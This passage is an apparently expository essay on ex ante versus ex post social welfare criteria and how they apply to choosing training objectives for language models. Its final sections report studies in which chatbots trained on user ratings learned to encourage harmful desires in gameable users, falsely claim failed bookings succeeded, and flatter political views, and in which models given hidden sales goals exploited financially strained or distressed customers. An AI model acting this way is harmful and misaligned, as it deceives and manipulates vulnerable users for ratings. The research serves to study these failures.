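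This conflict does not depend on a particular measure of inequality. Adler and Sanchirico point out that taking from the poorer person in some state widens the gap in that state, but narrows the gap between expected utilities if that person is richer on average. The gap can even widen in every state while expected utilities move closer together. Suppose two people have utilities of 40 and 60 in one state and 80 and 20 in another, equally likely state, so their expected utilities are 60 and 40. A policy changes their utilities to 20 and 80 in the first state and 90 and 10 in the second. The gap grows in both states, but expected utilities become 55 and 45. Under any W that satisfies the Pigou–Dalton principle, this change is an improvement ex ante and a worsening ex post.

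The ex post criterion can also go against what everyone wants. Mongin and Pivato compare two gambles in which a fair coin determines who gets the larger amount.

| Gamble | Each person's expected utility | Sum of square roots, in either state |
|---|---|---|
| One person gets 9, the other 81 | 45 | 3 + 9 = 12 |
| One person gets 25, the other 64 | 44.5 | 5 + 8 = 13 |

Both people prefer the gamble with 9 and 81, but the ex post criterion with square roots favours the gamble with 25 and 64, so it violates the ex ante Pareto principle.

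Adler and Sanchirico prove that every continuous W that satisfies the Pigou–Dalton principle leads to such violations. Take any unequal list of utilities, and let a lottery assign people to places on the list, with every arrangement equally likely. Everyone's expected utility is then the average, k. Giving everyone k for certain is strictly better ex post, because it removes the inequality without changing the total. Because W is continuous, giving everyone a sufficiently small amount less than k is also better ex post. But everyone prefers the lottery, because it gives them an expected utility of k.

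### The unlucky user

The same conflict occurs in case 2 of the thousand-prompt example, where policy P gives each of the 100 users an average of 0.80, while policy Q gives 99 of them 0.85 and one −3. If every user is equally likely to be the one who gets −3, each expects Q's overall mean of 0.8115 under Q and 0.80 under P. All 100 therefore prefer Q if they care only about their own expected score.

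Square roots don't work for negative scores, so let W be the average over users of f(u) = −exp(−u), where u is a user's mean score. This function is increasing and strictly concave, and adding the same constant to every user's score doesn't change how W ranks the options. For P, W is −exp(−0.80) ≈ −0.449. For Q, it is 0.99 × (−0.427) + 0.01 × (−20.09) ≈ −0.624, whoever the unlucky user turns out to be. The ex post criterion ranks P higher. The ex ante criterion with the same f ranks Q higher, with a value of −exp(−0.8115) ≈ −0.444.

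The ex post ranking depends on how strongly f penalises low scores. With f(u) = −exp(−ku), P ranks above Q for any k above about 0.13, but below that Q ranks higher because of its higher mean.

The ex ante verdict depends on not knowing who will be harmed. If the developer discovers that the unlucky user is the only one who writes in a certain language, that user's expected score under Q is −3 and everyone else's is 0.85. Q is then worth −0.624 ex ante as well, and both criteria pick P. A developer who relied on the ex ante criterion could approve Q before studying the failures and reject it afterwards, even though no user's experience had changed.

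### Whether unanimity should decide

The natural objection to the ex post criterion is that a planner should not reject an option everybody prefers. Adler and Sanchirico reply that each person considers only their own prospects, while the planner also cares about the distribution. They add that the planner never rejects an option that turns out better for everyone. In the square-root example, whoever gets 9 would have been better off with 25, but whoever gets 81 would have been worse off with 64.

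They apply the point to public health, using a comparison by the legal scholar Daniel Markovits. Mass vaccination imposes a small burden on everyone, while quarantine imposes a large burden on the few who fall ill. If everyone faces the same risk and quarantine has the higher expected welfare, everyone prefers quarantine in advance. An ex post planner may still insist on vaccination because quarantine concentrates the burden on a few people.

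Fleurbaey's defence extends his argument about the device with an unreadable name. In case 2, the planner can take into account that someone is certain to average −3, even though each user has only a 1% chance of being that person. When everyone shares the same fate, however, the planner knows no more than they do about the outcome. Fleurbaey therefore keeps the Pareto principle for shared risks but gives it up as a general rule.

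Some ex post criteria violate even this limited principle. Suppose everyone can have either a certain utility of 100 or a coin toss that gives them all 0 or all 210. The toss gives everyone an expected utility of 105, and there is no inequality whichever way the coin lands. But for two people, the expected sum of the square roots of their utilities is 20 for the certain option and about 14.5 for the toss. Adler and Sanchirico acknowledge that some readers will find this paternalism troubling, and note that rank-weighted functions like Gini's avoid it. When everyone has the same utility, the Gini function equals that utility, so it adds no risk aversion.

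Unanimity is a weaker justification when people disagree about the probabilities. Mongin and Pivato describe a gamble with two possible states. In the first, one person gains 20 and the other loses 10, and in the second the roles are reversed. Each person assigns a probability of 60% to the state in which they win, so both expect to gain 8. If we increase the loss from 10 to 22, each still expects a gain, now of 3.2, although the payoffs total −2 in either state. Their agreement is what Mongin calls spurious unanimity, because it results from beliefs that cannot both be right.

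### Compromises

Any criterion that ranks the shared fate above the coin toss, and the coin toss above the fixed winner, must give up two attractive axioms. Ranking the shared fate above the coin toss violates the ex ante Pareto principle, because Ann and Bob are each indifferent between the two. Ranking the coin toss above the fixed winner, as Diamond does, conflicts with statewise dominance. The proposed compromises either accept both violations or give up part of the ranking.

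Ben-Porath, Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed the min-of-means rule. The planner chooses several sets of weights, each summing to 1 across the cells of the table of people and states. A policy's value is its lowest weighted average under any set. In Mongin and Pivato's illustration, one set gives Ann weights of 0.3 on heads and 0.4 on tails, and gives Bob 0.2 and 0.1. Three more sets come from swapping the people, the states or both. The lowest averages are then 0.3 for the fixed winner, 0.4 for the coin toss and 0.5 for the shared fate, which is the intuitive ranking. Mongin and Pivato object that it is unclear what the weights mean or how a planner should choose them.

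A simpler proposal is to blend the two criteria,

λW(E[u]) + (1 − λ)E[W(u)],

with λ between 0 and 1. For the Gini function and λ = ½, this gives 0.25, 0.375 and 0.5. Gajdos and Maurin generalised the idea in *Unequal Uncertainties and Uncertain Inequalities* (2004). They show that a small number of axioms rule out both pure criteria, so that the value of a policy must lie strictly between its ex ante and ex post values. As Mongin and Pivato explain, their Pareto condition is weaker than the usual one. Society has to follow a unanimous preference only if people hold it both ex ante and ex post.

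These compromises also produce violations when there are no ties. If we reduce the prize in the shared-fate lottery to 0.99, Ann and Bob both prefer the coin toss, but the Gini blend still ranks the shared fate higher, by 0.495 to 0.375. If we instead reduce only the coin toss's prize to 0.99, the fixed winner has a better outcome in both states, but the blend ranks the coin toss higher, by 0.371 to 0.25. According to Mongin and Pivato, Fleurbaey made the general criticism in 2010 that weighted averages can inherit the faults of both criteria.

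Fleurbaey's alternative keeps statewise dominance and applies the Pareto principle where he thinks it is safe. For each state, he finds the equally distributed equivalent e(u), the utility level that would be exactly as good as the actual distribution u if everyone had it. The value of a policy is the expected value of this level, E[e(u)].

1. By dominance, we can replace the distribution in each state with one where everyone has that state's e, without making the policy better or worse.
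2. Everyone now shares the same fate, so the Pareto principle for shared risks applies.
3. Everyone therefore prefers the policy with the higher expected e, and so must society.

If e comes from the sum of square roots, it is the square of the average square root. The equivalent is 0.25 for a result of (1, 0), 1 for (1, 1) and 0 for (0, 0). In case 2, using the exponential function, Q is equivalent to giving every user an average of 0.47, well below P's 0.80.

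| Compromise | Fixed winner | Coin toss | Shared fate | Ex ante Pareto | Statewise dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-of-means, four sets of weights | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | Violates | Violates |
| Equal blend, Gini function | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.5 | Violates | Violates |
| Expected equally distributed equivalent, square roots | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | Satisfies only in special cases, such as shared risks | Satisfies |

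Someone who shares Diamond's intuition will object that the last of these still treats the coin toss and the fixed winner as equally good. Another drawback is that whether one person should gamble can depend on how well off someone else is who has nothing at stake. Suppose that Ann can have 100 for certain or toss a coin for 0 or 210, and that her choice has no effect on Bob. If Bob has 0, the expected equivalent is 25 for the certain option and 26.25 for the toss, so the toss ranks higher. If Bob has 100, it is 100 for the certain option and about 87.5 for the toss, so the certain option ranks higher.

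Adding up a separate function of each person's utility avoids this, since Bob's contribution is the same on both sides. *Ex post approaches to prioritarianism and sufficientarianism* (Adler, Bossert and colleagues, 2025) builds on a related condition, prospect independence of the unconcerned. Prioritarians give a benefit more weight the worse off its recipient is, and sufficientarians give priority to people below some threshold. The condition also has a drawback, since the ex post sum of square roots satisfies it but rejected the shared gamble that everyone wanted.

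Fleurbaey also describes a way, taken from the economists Deschamps and Gevers, to recover the full intuitive ranking. If people live with their prospects for a while before the coin lands, those prospects may affect their welfare. Suppose a person's lifetime utility is the average of their expected utility at the start and their final result, and society maximises the expected utility of whoever turns out worse off. The fixed winner is then worth 0, the coin toss 0.25 and the shared fate 0.5. This works only if the prospects make a real difference to people's lives. If the prize arrives before anyone has had time to enjoy the chance of winning it, the coin toss loses its advantage over the fixed winner.

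### Equal risks and catastrophes

Not everyone agrees that a shared fate is best, especially when people may die. In 1980 the decision analyst Ralph Keeney identified a conflict between two common attitudes to public danger, risk equity and catastrophe avoidance. People who value risk equity prefer to spread a given total risk evenly. Those who want to avoid catastrophe prefer fewer deaths at once when the expected number is the same. Fleurbaey works through the conflict using cases with two people and one expected death.

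| Situation | No deaths | One death | Two deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| One known victim | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Independent risks of 50% each | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Both die or neither does | 50% | 0% | 50% |

Risk equity ranks the independent risks above the known victim. Catastrophe avoidance ranks one certain death above an even chance of two. Suppose society assigns a value v(d) to each number of deaths d and maximises its expected value. Each move down one row of the table changes that expected value by ¼v(0) − ½v(1) + ¼v(2). So if replacing the known victim with independent risks is an improvement, replacing the independent risks with a joint risk is an equally large improvement. Society must then prefer an even chance of two deaths to one certain death, which contradicts catastrophe avoidance.

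Keeney's result applies to an ex post criterion that depends only on the number of deaths, so a planner can avoid it by adding other considerations. Mongin and Pivato mention a 1985 proposal by Keeney and Winkler that sums three terms, one each for catastrophe avoidance, ex ante equality and ex post equality.

Fleurbaey doubts that catastrophe avoidance should be an axiom. It seems fairer for n people to have a 1/n chance of all gaining $10 than for one of them to gain $10 for certain. By symmetry, a 1/n risk that they all lose $10 should be better than one person losing it for certain, and he sees premature death as a larger loss of the same kind. He allows two exceptions. Someone might care above all about how many people suffer a very large loss, as in triage. The death of a whole population would also prevent its descendants from existing, so the harm could grow faster than the number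 of deaths.

The same question arises if a language model's failures are correlated. Suppose policy Q, instead of always failing one user, has a 1% chance of a fault that gives all 100 users an average of −3, and otherwise gives them all 0.85. Each user still expects 0.8115, so nothing changes ex ante. The ex post average of −exp(−u) also stays at −0.624 and still favours P. But the expected equally distributed equivalent rises from 0.47 to 0.8115, so Fleurbaey's criterion now favours Q. A planner who used it would refuse to fail one user for certain but accept a 1% chance of failing everyone. Anyone who thinks the common failure is worse needs a reason other than inequality.

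### How well off is each person?

Both criteria start from a number for how well off each person is in each state. Even this step is difficult. Fleurbaey and Zuber (2022) prove in *A new puzzle in the social evaluation of risk* that no way of evaluating a person's situation can satisfy three principles together: rationality, respect for the person's own preferences, and informational parsimony, which excludes attitudes to risk from the assessment of riskless situations.

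If we take rationality to mean expected utility, parsimony can conflict with respecting people's preferences. Suppose two people agree that more money is better, but one prefers an even chance of $100 to a certain $40, and the other prefers the $40. By parsimony, we should assign the same value to a given certain income for both of them. Averaging those values, weighted by probability, then gives both people the same ranking of the gamble and the $40, so we fail to respect one person's preference. If we use different values to respect both preferences, how well off someone is with a certain $40 depends on how they feel about gambles that aren't on offer.

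The puzzle is about how to measure one person's well-being, so choosing between W(E[u]) and E[W(u)] does not resolve it. Fleurbaey and Zuber stress that the puzzle matters for social evaluation when some people's preferences are unknown. A planner who knows people's outcomes but not their attitudes to risk may lack the utilities that both criteria require.

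## Who or what counts as an individual in training

Both criteria start from a table with a row for each individual and a column for each state. In training, each state can be a prompt the model might receive. The rows are harder to choose, because they could represent users or objectives, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Diamond's objection is about fairness to individuals, so it applies only if the rows represent something that can be treated unfairly.

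### Objectives as individuals

If the rows are objectives, the table is easy to fill in, because every response gets a score on each objective. But suppose helpfulness and harmlessness replace A and B in Diamond's example. One policy always scores 1 on helpfulness and 0 on harmlessness, while another tosses a coin to decide which objective gets the 1. It would be odd to prefer the coin toss on the grounds that harmlessness deserves a chance, since a developer who wants a balance between objectives wants it for the sake of the people the responses affect.

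Kinney (2025), in *Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms*, uses this difference to defend a weighted sum. Someone choosing a prediction algorithm may care about several measures of accuracy and fairness that conflict. For each measure, Kinney imagines an agent who cares about nothing else and has a utility function over its possible values. The indifference half of the ex ante Pareto principle requires the person choosing to be indifferent between two lotteries over the measures' values whenever all these agents are. If that person's preferences also satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, then by Harsanyi's theorem the overall value is a weighted sum of the agents' utilities, plus a constant. Kinney leaves the weights and the shapes of the utility functions to moral and political debate.

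Kinney considers an objection from Fleurbaey and the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve that two lotteries can look equally good to every agent in advance even though only one risks a terrible result for somebody. Kinney accepts that this matters when the utilities represent the well-being of real people, because a gain to one person doesn't undo a loss to another. But Kinney's agents are imaginary, and would be "viciously myopic" if they existed, so leaving one of them badly off doesn't wrong anyone.

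The reply answers the objection but weakens Kinney's argument. Kinney defends the Pareto condition partly because it gives every agent's interests equal consideration. If the agents have no claim to fair treatment, it is unclear why they have a claim to equal consideration.

The condition could instead rest on the assumption that a developer has no reason to prefer either of two policies when every objective has the same average under both. But developers may care about how scores combine. Suppose one policy scores 1 on both helpfulness and harmlessness for half the prompts and 0 on both for the rest. Another scores 1 on helpfulness alone for half the prompts and 1 on harmlessness alone for the rest. Both objectives average 0.5 under either policy. A developer might still prefer the first, because the second policy's harmful responses are also its helpful ones, and harmful instructions do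 more damage when they work. This preference follows the same pattern as preferring the shared fate to the coin toss, but the reason for it isn't equality.

Kinney's framework can handle such cases by adding a measure that depends on the combination of scores. The theorem then applies to the longer list. But each added measure makes the condition rule out less, as with Broome's richer descriptions of outcomes.

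A more serious problem is that the people affected have no rows of their own. Kinney applies the method to COMPAS, an algorithm used in criminal sentencing to predict whether defendants will reoffend. By Kinney's estimate, COMPAS wrongly classed people as future reoffenders at a rate of nearly 44% for Black defendants and 29% for others. This gap enters the weighted sum as a single fairness score of −0.145. The sum reflects the defendants' complaint only if someone has chosen a measure that captures it.

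### Users as individuals

If the rows are users, Diamond's objection makes sense, but most of the table is empty because each prompt comes from one user and usually doesn't affect the others. If user i sends a share sᵢ of all prompts and gets a mean score of mᵢ, the average over prompts is Σᵢ sᵢmᵢ. The standard objective therefore weights users by how many prompts they send.

Suppose a heavy user sends 90 prompts and a light user sends 10.

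| | Heavy user's mean | Light user's mean | Average over prompts | Average over users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy H | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| Policy E | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Policy H has the higher average over prompts, although it gives the heavy user only 0.10 more than policy E and the light user 0.60 less. In this average, a gain to the heavy user can offset a loss to the light user up to nine times as large. A developer who wants to weight users equally can divide each prompt's score by the number of prompts from the same user. This would change nothing in the thousand-prompt example, because every user sent ten prompts.

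Harsanyi's theorem supports both averages equally well, because each is a weighted sum of the two users' means, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 in one and 0.5 each in the other. The right choice depends on what the scores measure. If every response adds its score to the user's welfare, choosing H over E gives the heavy user 90 × 0.10 = 9 units and takes 10 × 0.60 = 6 from the light user, so a utilitarian should choose H. If a user's mean score instead measures how well the service meets that person's needs, and both people's needs matter equally, E is better. The light user's ten prompts might all concern a serious illness, while the heavy user's 90 ask for help with routine emails. Comparisons between responses to the same prompt can't show that difference.

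Traffic can also depend on the policy. If the light user stops sending prompts after two poor responses from H, the average over the remaining 92 prompts rises from 0.83 to 0.88, even though nobody gets better responses. The version of Harsanyi's theorem that most resembles the training objective assumes fixed state probabilities, so it doesn't cover a policy that drives away the people it serves badly.

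Weighting users equally corrects for differences in traffic but adds no aversion to inequality, so a gain of 0.1 to the better-served user still cancels a loss of 0.1 to the other. Developers who train on groups of users that differ in size face the same choice of weights.

### The unit of evaluation

A developer who wants to penalise inequality or very bad results needs a function other than a weighted sum, and must choose the unit of evaluation, meaning what counts as one outcome. The unit could be a response, a conversation, a user's whole experience or a group's average.

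In the thousand-prompt example, the result depends heavily on who or what counts as an individual. Policy Q's ten failures affect ten different users in case 1 and a single user in case 2. The table again applies f(u) = −exp(−u), this time to three different units, and averages the results.

| Unit of evaluation | P | Q, case 1 | Q, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each response | −0.449 | −0.624 | −0.624 |
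| Each user's mean score | −0.449 | −0.447 | −0.624 |
| Mean score of the whole service | −0.449 | −0.444 | −0.444 |

Q is worse than P in both cases if the unit is a response, and better in both if the unit is the whole service. Only the middle row distinguishes ten users with one bad response each from one user with ten. In that row, Q is slightly better in case 1 because each user's nine good responses make up for the bad one. That would be reasonable if the bad response were a poor restaurant tip, but not if it were advice that leads to an injury.

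### Three criteria from reinforcement learning

Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning have studied a similar choice. Their agents take a series of actions and receive a list of rewards after each one, with one reward per objective. The return G is the sum of these lists over a complete run, called an episode, often with later rewards discounted. A utility function u turns a list into a single number. In *It's a matter of timescale*, Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) distinguish three criteria by where u is applied.

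- Scalarised expected returns (SER) is u(E[G]). It averages the returns over episodes, then applies u, so it is an ex ante criterion.
- Expected scalarised returns (ESR) is E[u(G)]. It applies u to each episode's return, then averages, so it is an ex post criterion with the episode as its unit.
- Returns of scalarised rewards (RSR) is E[Σₜ γᵗu(Rₜ)], where Rₜ is the list of rewards at step t and γ is the discount factor. It applies u at every step and adds up the results, so its unit is a single step.

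For a chatbot, a step can be a response and an episode a conversation. Suppose each conversation has two responses, there is no discounting, and u is the lower of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores. Three policies give these results.

| Policy | Scores (helpfulness, harmlessness) | RSR | ESR | SER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | (2, 2), then (2, 2) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Alternating | (5, 0), then (0, 5) | 0 | 5 | 5 |
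| Specialised | Half of conversations (6, 0) twice, half (0, 6) twice | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Each criterion selects a different policy. The alternating policy totals (5, 5) in every conversation, so under ESR a harmless second response can make up for a harmful first one. The specialised policy averages (6, 6) only across conversations, so under SER harmless conversations can make up for harmful ones. If u were a weighted sum, all three criteria would select the same policy.

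*Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024) recommends ESR when people care about the result of each episode and SER when they care about the average over many. This advice doesn't settle which to use for a chatbot, because a company that runs millions of conversations may care about their average, but a user who has only one cares about how that one goes.

Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance*, recommend SER for a power plant whose pollution limit covers a whole year, since emissions can then vary from day to day, and ESR for one that pays a fine for every day over the limit. They also show that the riskier option can be better under ESR, using the utility function x₁² + x₂², which rewards extreme results. One lottery gives (4, 3) or (2, 3) with equal probability, and another gives (1, 3) with 90% probability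 and (10, 2) otherwise. The first is better under SER, by 18 to 12.02, but the riskier second one is better under ESR, by 19.4 to 19.

Mertens and colleagues argue that several units can matter at once. They simulate a company that assigns three workers to three toxic tasks each day for 30 days. Each worker's dose is a separate reward, so here the objectives do correspond to people. The utility functions are S-shaped, with thresholds at doses of 25 a day and 400 a month. In the simulation, a skilled worker who always does the most toxic task receives a dose of about 17.5 a day, which is below the daily threshold but adds up to 525 over the month, above the monthly threshold.

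The policy trained with RSR mostly kept workers on the tasks that suited their skills. The ESR policy rotated workers among tasks, which kept everyone's total near 400 but sometimes put workers over the daily threshold. The SER policy protected the two more skilled workers and left the third worse off. A policy trained on the product of all three utilities gave the least skilled worker the most toxic task even more often.

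The S-shape helps explain this sacrifice. Once a worker is far above the threshold, further exposure hardly lowers their utility, so the objective can favor concentrating the harm on one person. A non-linear function protects the worst-off only if it has the right shape. The simulation is a small illustration with three random seeds, and it used a different algorithm for each criterion, which may account for some of the differences.

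### Why the usual recursion fails

Standard reinforcement learning relies on the Bellman recursion. The value of a situation s is the highest expected sum, over the available actions a, of the immediate reward and the discounted value of the next situation s′:

V(s) = maxₐ E[r(s, a) + γV(s′)].

This works because rewards add up. Whatever the agent has already earned is a constant, so it doesn't affect the best next action. Under ESR with a non-linear u, the agent can't ignore past rewards, because u(past + future) generally differs from u(past) + u(future).

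*AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which u is log x₁ + log x₂ and three actions lead to returns of (9, 1), (4, 4) and (1, 9). The middle action is best under ESR, with a utility of log 16 compared with log 9 for the others. If the agent has already earned (2, 0), the totals become (11, 1), (6, 4) and (3, 9), and the third action is best, with log 27 compared with log 24 for the second and log 11 for the first. The best action therefore depends on what the agent earned earlier, even when its current situation and available actions are the same.

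The usual remedy is to include the accumulated rewards in the description of the situation. Kim, Suh and colleagues then reward each action by the amount it changes u, so the rewards add up to the utility of the whole episode. In the alternating conversation above, the first response earns 0 and the second earns 5. A chatbot can already see the earlier messages in a conversation, which are usually enough to work out the earlier scores. If the unit is a user's whole experience, the training procedure also needs a record of that user's other conversations.

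SER poses a different problem, because the value of an action depends on what the policy does the rest of the time. The developer therefore has to optimise the whole distribution of behaviour together. In the same example, the best policy chooses (9, 1) or (1, 9) with equal probability, which gives an expected return of (5, 5) and a utility of log 25. Always taking the same action gives only log 9. RSR avoids both problems because u(Rₜ) is an ordinary reward that can be added up.

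Kim, Suh and colleagues combine SER and ESR in the form G(E[F(R)]), where R is now the return of an episode. F converts R into one or more utilities, and G takes their averages as input. A developer could use F to penalise bad conversations and G to keep the averages balanced. Their algorithm learns from a fixed dataset, which earlier methods could do for SER but not for ESR. The data must cover the relevant combinations of situations and accumulated rewards, which is much more demanding than covering the situations alone. They test it in environments that include a simulated taxi and a maze, which are far simpler than conversations with a language model.

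### Outcomes that contain further uncertainty

Choosing a unit also means deciding which outcomes to treat as certain. A user's mean score is a definite outcome if the unit is the user, but an average over uncertain prompts if the unit is the response. Even the score of a single response may depend on what the user does with it. Hild (2001), in *The Instability of Robust Aggregation*, illustrates the general point with a company deciding whether to build a factory in Europe. "The factory is built" can be a certain consequence in a simple model, but in a more detailed model it is a gamble that depends on the exchange rate.

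The same group can reach opposite decisions at different levels of detail. In *Flipping and ex post aggregation*, Hild, Jeffrey and Risse (2003) describe how ex post aggregation can keep reversing a group's preference as its members add information. Their 2008 chapter, *Preference Aggregation after Harsanyi*, illustrates this with Alice and Bob, who must decide together whether to order dessert. Going without is worth 0 to each. Dessert is worth 8 to Alice and 4 to Bob, a total of 12, so they should order it.

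They then consider that dessert will be either ice cream or pie. Alice values these at −16 and 16, and thinks pie has a 75% chance. Bob values them at 16 and −32, and thinks ice cream has a 75% chance. Their expected values are still 8 and 4. But if we add their values for each dessert and average their probabilities, ice cream is worth 0 to the group, pie is worth −16, and each has a 50% chance. Dessert is now worth −8 to the group, so they should skip it. When they also distinguish chocolate from vanilla ice cream, the group's value returns to 12, while Alice's and Bob's own expected values remain 8 and 4.

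These reversals happen because Alice and Bob disagree about the probabilities. They don't arise in Harsanyi's framework, or in training when the developer applies a fixed-weight sum to a single distribution of prompts. But with a non-linear criterion, the level of detail matters even when everyone agrees on the probabilities, as the different verdicts on P and Q show.

In principle, the group could avoid reversals by describing every outcome in all the detail anyone might care about. Hild, Jeffrey and Risse consider this beyond human powers and conclude that ex post aggregation "looks like a pipe dream". Their conclusion is too strong for a developer who has a reason to stop at a particular level of detail. For example, if a single response can cause serious injury, the response is a sensible unit even though its effects remain uncertain.

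### Expectations depend on descriptions

Ex ante aggregation avoids this instability, which Hild counts in its favour. But it has a related problem with the rows of the table. Mahtani (2017) argues in *The ex ante pareto principle* that a person's prospects can depend on how we describe that person.

Mahtani's *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* (2020) gives the example of a doctor with one dose of medicine and two patients, Alice and Belinda. A full dose is worth 10 to a patient, half a dose 4, and none 0. The doctor knows that a Ms Smith has arrived and a Ms Jones is running late, but not which of them is Alice. She can give the full dose to the first arrival or split it.

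| Policy | Alice | Belinda | Ms Smith | Ms Jones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full dose to the first arrival | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Split the dose | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

When the patients are described by first name, both have better prospects if the first arrival gets the full dose, so the ex ante Pareto principle favours that policy. The principle doesn't rank the policies if the patients are described by surname, because one patient then does better and the other does worse. The people and the doctor's information are the same in both descriptions.

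A developer faces the same ambiguity in case 2, where Q fails one user out of 100. Suppose the developer knows that user is one of 20 speakers of a certain dialect, but doesn't know which accounts belong to those speakers. The developer can still refer to "the first dialect speaker to join", "the second" and so on. The last column applies f to each person's expected score and averages the results.

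| How the developer describes users | Lowest expected score under Q | Ex ante value of Q |
|---|---|---|
| By account number | 0.8115 | −0.444 |
| By dialect and order of joining | 0.6575 | −0.446 |
| As "the user whom Q fails" and 99 others | −3 | −0.624 |

Policy P gives everyone 0.80 and has a value of −0.449 under any description. Everyone therefore does better under Q if the developer describes users by account number, but each dialect speaker expects to do worse. Under the last description, Q has the same value ex ante and ex post, and P ranks above Q.

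Mahtani rejects the idea of choosing one correct set of descriptions, because deciding which characteristics are relevant is a moral choice. One alternative is to favour a policy if everyone does at least as well, and someone does better, under at least one set of descriptions. But this turns the Pareto principle into utilitarianism in almost every case. Suppose six people, numbered 1 to 6, have prospects of 6, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and someone has rolled a die without showing the result. We can describe one person as "whoever matches the number on the die" and the others as the next person along, the one after that and so on. Under these descriptions, each person has an expected value of 2, one-sixth of the total, so a policy with a higher total looks better for everyone.

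The phrase "a random user" also makes a policy that raises the mean score over users appear to benefit everybody, even if it lowers the scores of a known group. This is because a random user's expected score is the mean over all users.

Mahtani prefers a stricter reading, which requires a policy to be better under every acceptable set of descriptions. This removes the apparent unanimity for Q, because "the user whom Q fails" does worse under Q. *The Reflection Principle and the Ex-Ante Pareto Principle* (2024) objects that the stricter reading would block the use of lotteries to allocate goods fairly. In Diamond's example, a coin toss gives A and B each a 50% chance of getting the good, but it gives "the winner of the toss" a 100% chance and "the loser" none. Under those descriptions, the prospects are as unequal as if the good had gone to A outright.

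## Evidence that good averages can hide concentrated harm

Policy Q, whose ten bad responses barely moved its mean score, was an invented example, but real language models have learned similar behavior in simulations with artificial users. The researchers decide which simulated users are vulnerable, so they can check how the model treats them. Evidence from deployed models concerns real people but contains much less detail about who was harmed.

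### A chatbot trained on its users' ratings

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studies the effects of training a chatbot on feedback from its users. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to users simulated by other language models, which rated its messages. The researchers labeled the best-rated conversations thumbs-up and the worst-rated thumbs-down, then updated the model with Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which learns from individually rated responses instead of comparisons. They repeated the process until the average rating stopped rising.

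The conversations covered four kinds of use.

| Use | Situation | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | The user wants approval for a harmful desire, such as drug use | To encourage the desire |
| Booking | The booking tool fails, but the user can't see the error | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on an action | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | To leave out the risks, so that more users tried it |
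| Politics | The user's question gives away a political opinion | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

At first every user was "gameable", meaning that harmful responses could win a good rating from them. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and also appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. In the third setting, users who took the harmful action had a good experience and then rated the chatbot more highly, which Williams and colleagues concede is unrealistic.

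They also thought it unrealistic that every therapy user would reward encouragement, so they split those users into two groups. Gameable users had background descriptions implying that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the others seemed independent and rewarded good advice. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful desires while still giving appropriate advice to the vast majority. Differences between the groups that didn't imply gullibility had the same effect.

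Public benchmarks for toxic language and sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, did not detect this. Williams and colleagues found that models trained entirely on gameable users often scored about the same as before training, and that the therapy model trained with 2% gameable users showed no difference.

The researchers tried mixing standard safety data into the training data, up to 75% of the total. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations but improved the benchmark scores, so a developer could have concluded that the problem was shrinking. They also had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying that bookings had succeeded and instead learned to steer users away from booking.

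### Why the average rating favours targeting

Suppose that 98 of 100 users rate honest advice at 1 and encouragement of a harmful habit at −1, while the other two do the reverse. The average rating is 0.96 if everyone gets honest advice and −0.96 if everyone gets encouragement. A policy that encourages the two gameable users and gives the other 98 honest advice gets the maximum average of 1.

The targeted policy gains just 0.04 on average, but this small gain still matters because the best policy under the standard objective is the best one on each prompt, however rare that prompt is. On a gameable user's prompt, encouragement scores 2 more than honest advice, so the best policy multiplies the odds of encouragement by exp(2/β), or about 22,000 with a penalty strength of β = 0.2. If the starting model encouraged such a user once in 1,000 tries, the best policy would do so about 96% of the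 time. This rate is the same whether gameable users make up 2% of the population or 0.002%, though rarity can slow the learning because the model sees fewer examples and uses the same parameters for everyone.

KTO has a somewhat different objective, but Williams and colleagues expect manipulation to emerge under any method that optimises such ratings. They saw similar results in preliminary experiments with another method.

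Targeting requires a cue that distinguishes the two groups. Without one, the model's best option would be to give everyone honest advice. Paid annotators are harder to exploit individually because the model usually has no information about who will rate its response.

### Newer models with a hidden sales goal

In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (November 2026), Jiang, Li and colleagues tested 15 models, including several recent ones, as customer-service assistants with a goal that customers couldn't see. Unlike Williams and colleagues, who used training, they set the goal through instructions. They first asked each model up to 20 times which of two options it would recommend, then told it to promote the other one. In one example, an airline customer must choose between a $150 voucher and a $420 refund and mentions that money is extremely tight. Without a goal, the assistant recommended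 the refund every time. When told to promote the voucher, it cited the customer's lack of money as a reason to accept the voucher.

Fourteen of the 15 models promoted the hidden goal, and 12 used customers' distress or financial strain to do so. To test whether the models targeted vulnerable customers, Jiang and colleagues compared each one with an otherwise identical customer who reported the opposite, for example that money was not an issue, and measured how much more the goal raised exploitation for the vulnerable customer. Across the nine open models, the difference was 10.4 percentage points for financial strain and 6.7 for distress. Customers who had nobody to talk to fared no worse than their counterparts, and the goal raised exploitation 3.4 points less for customers who lacked knowledge than for those who had it.

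GPT-6.1 Sol was the exception. It promoted the goal in at most 2.1% of replies, even when its instructions offered points for success. So at least one recent model largely resists this kind of instruction, but the test did not address whether it would also resist many rounds of training on its users' ratings.

Such behaviour is difficult to detect from a model's output. Jiang and colleagues trained classifiers to separate exploitative sales pitches from ordinary ones using only the reply, and the classifiers were right 79% of the time. Language models acting as judges without such training averaged at most 62% accuracy.

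### The GPT-4o update

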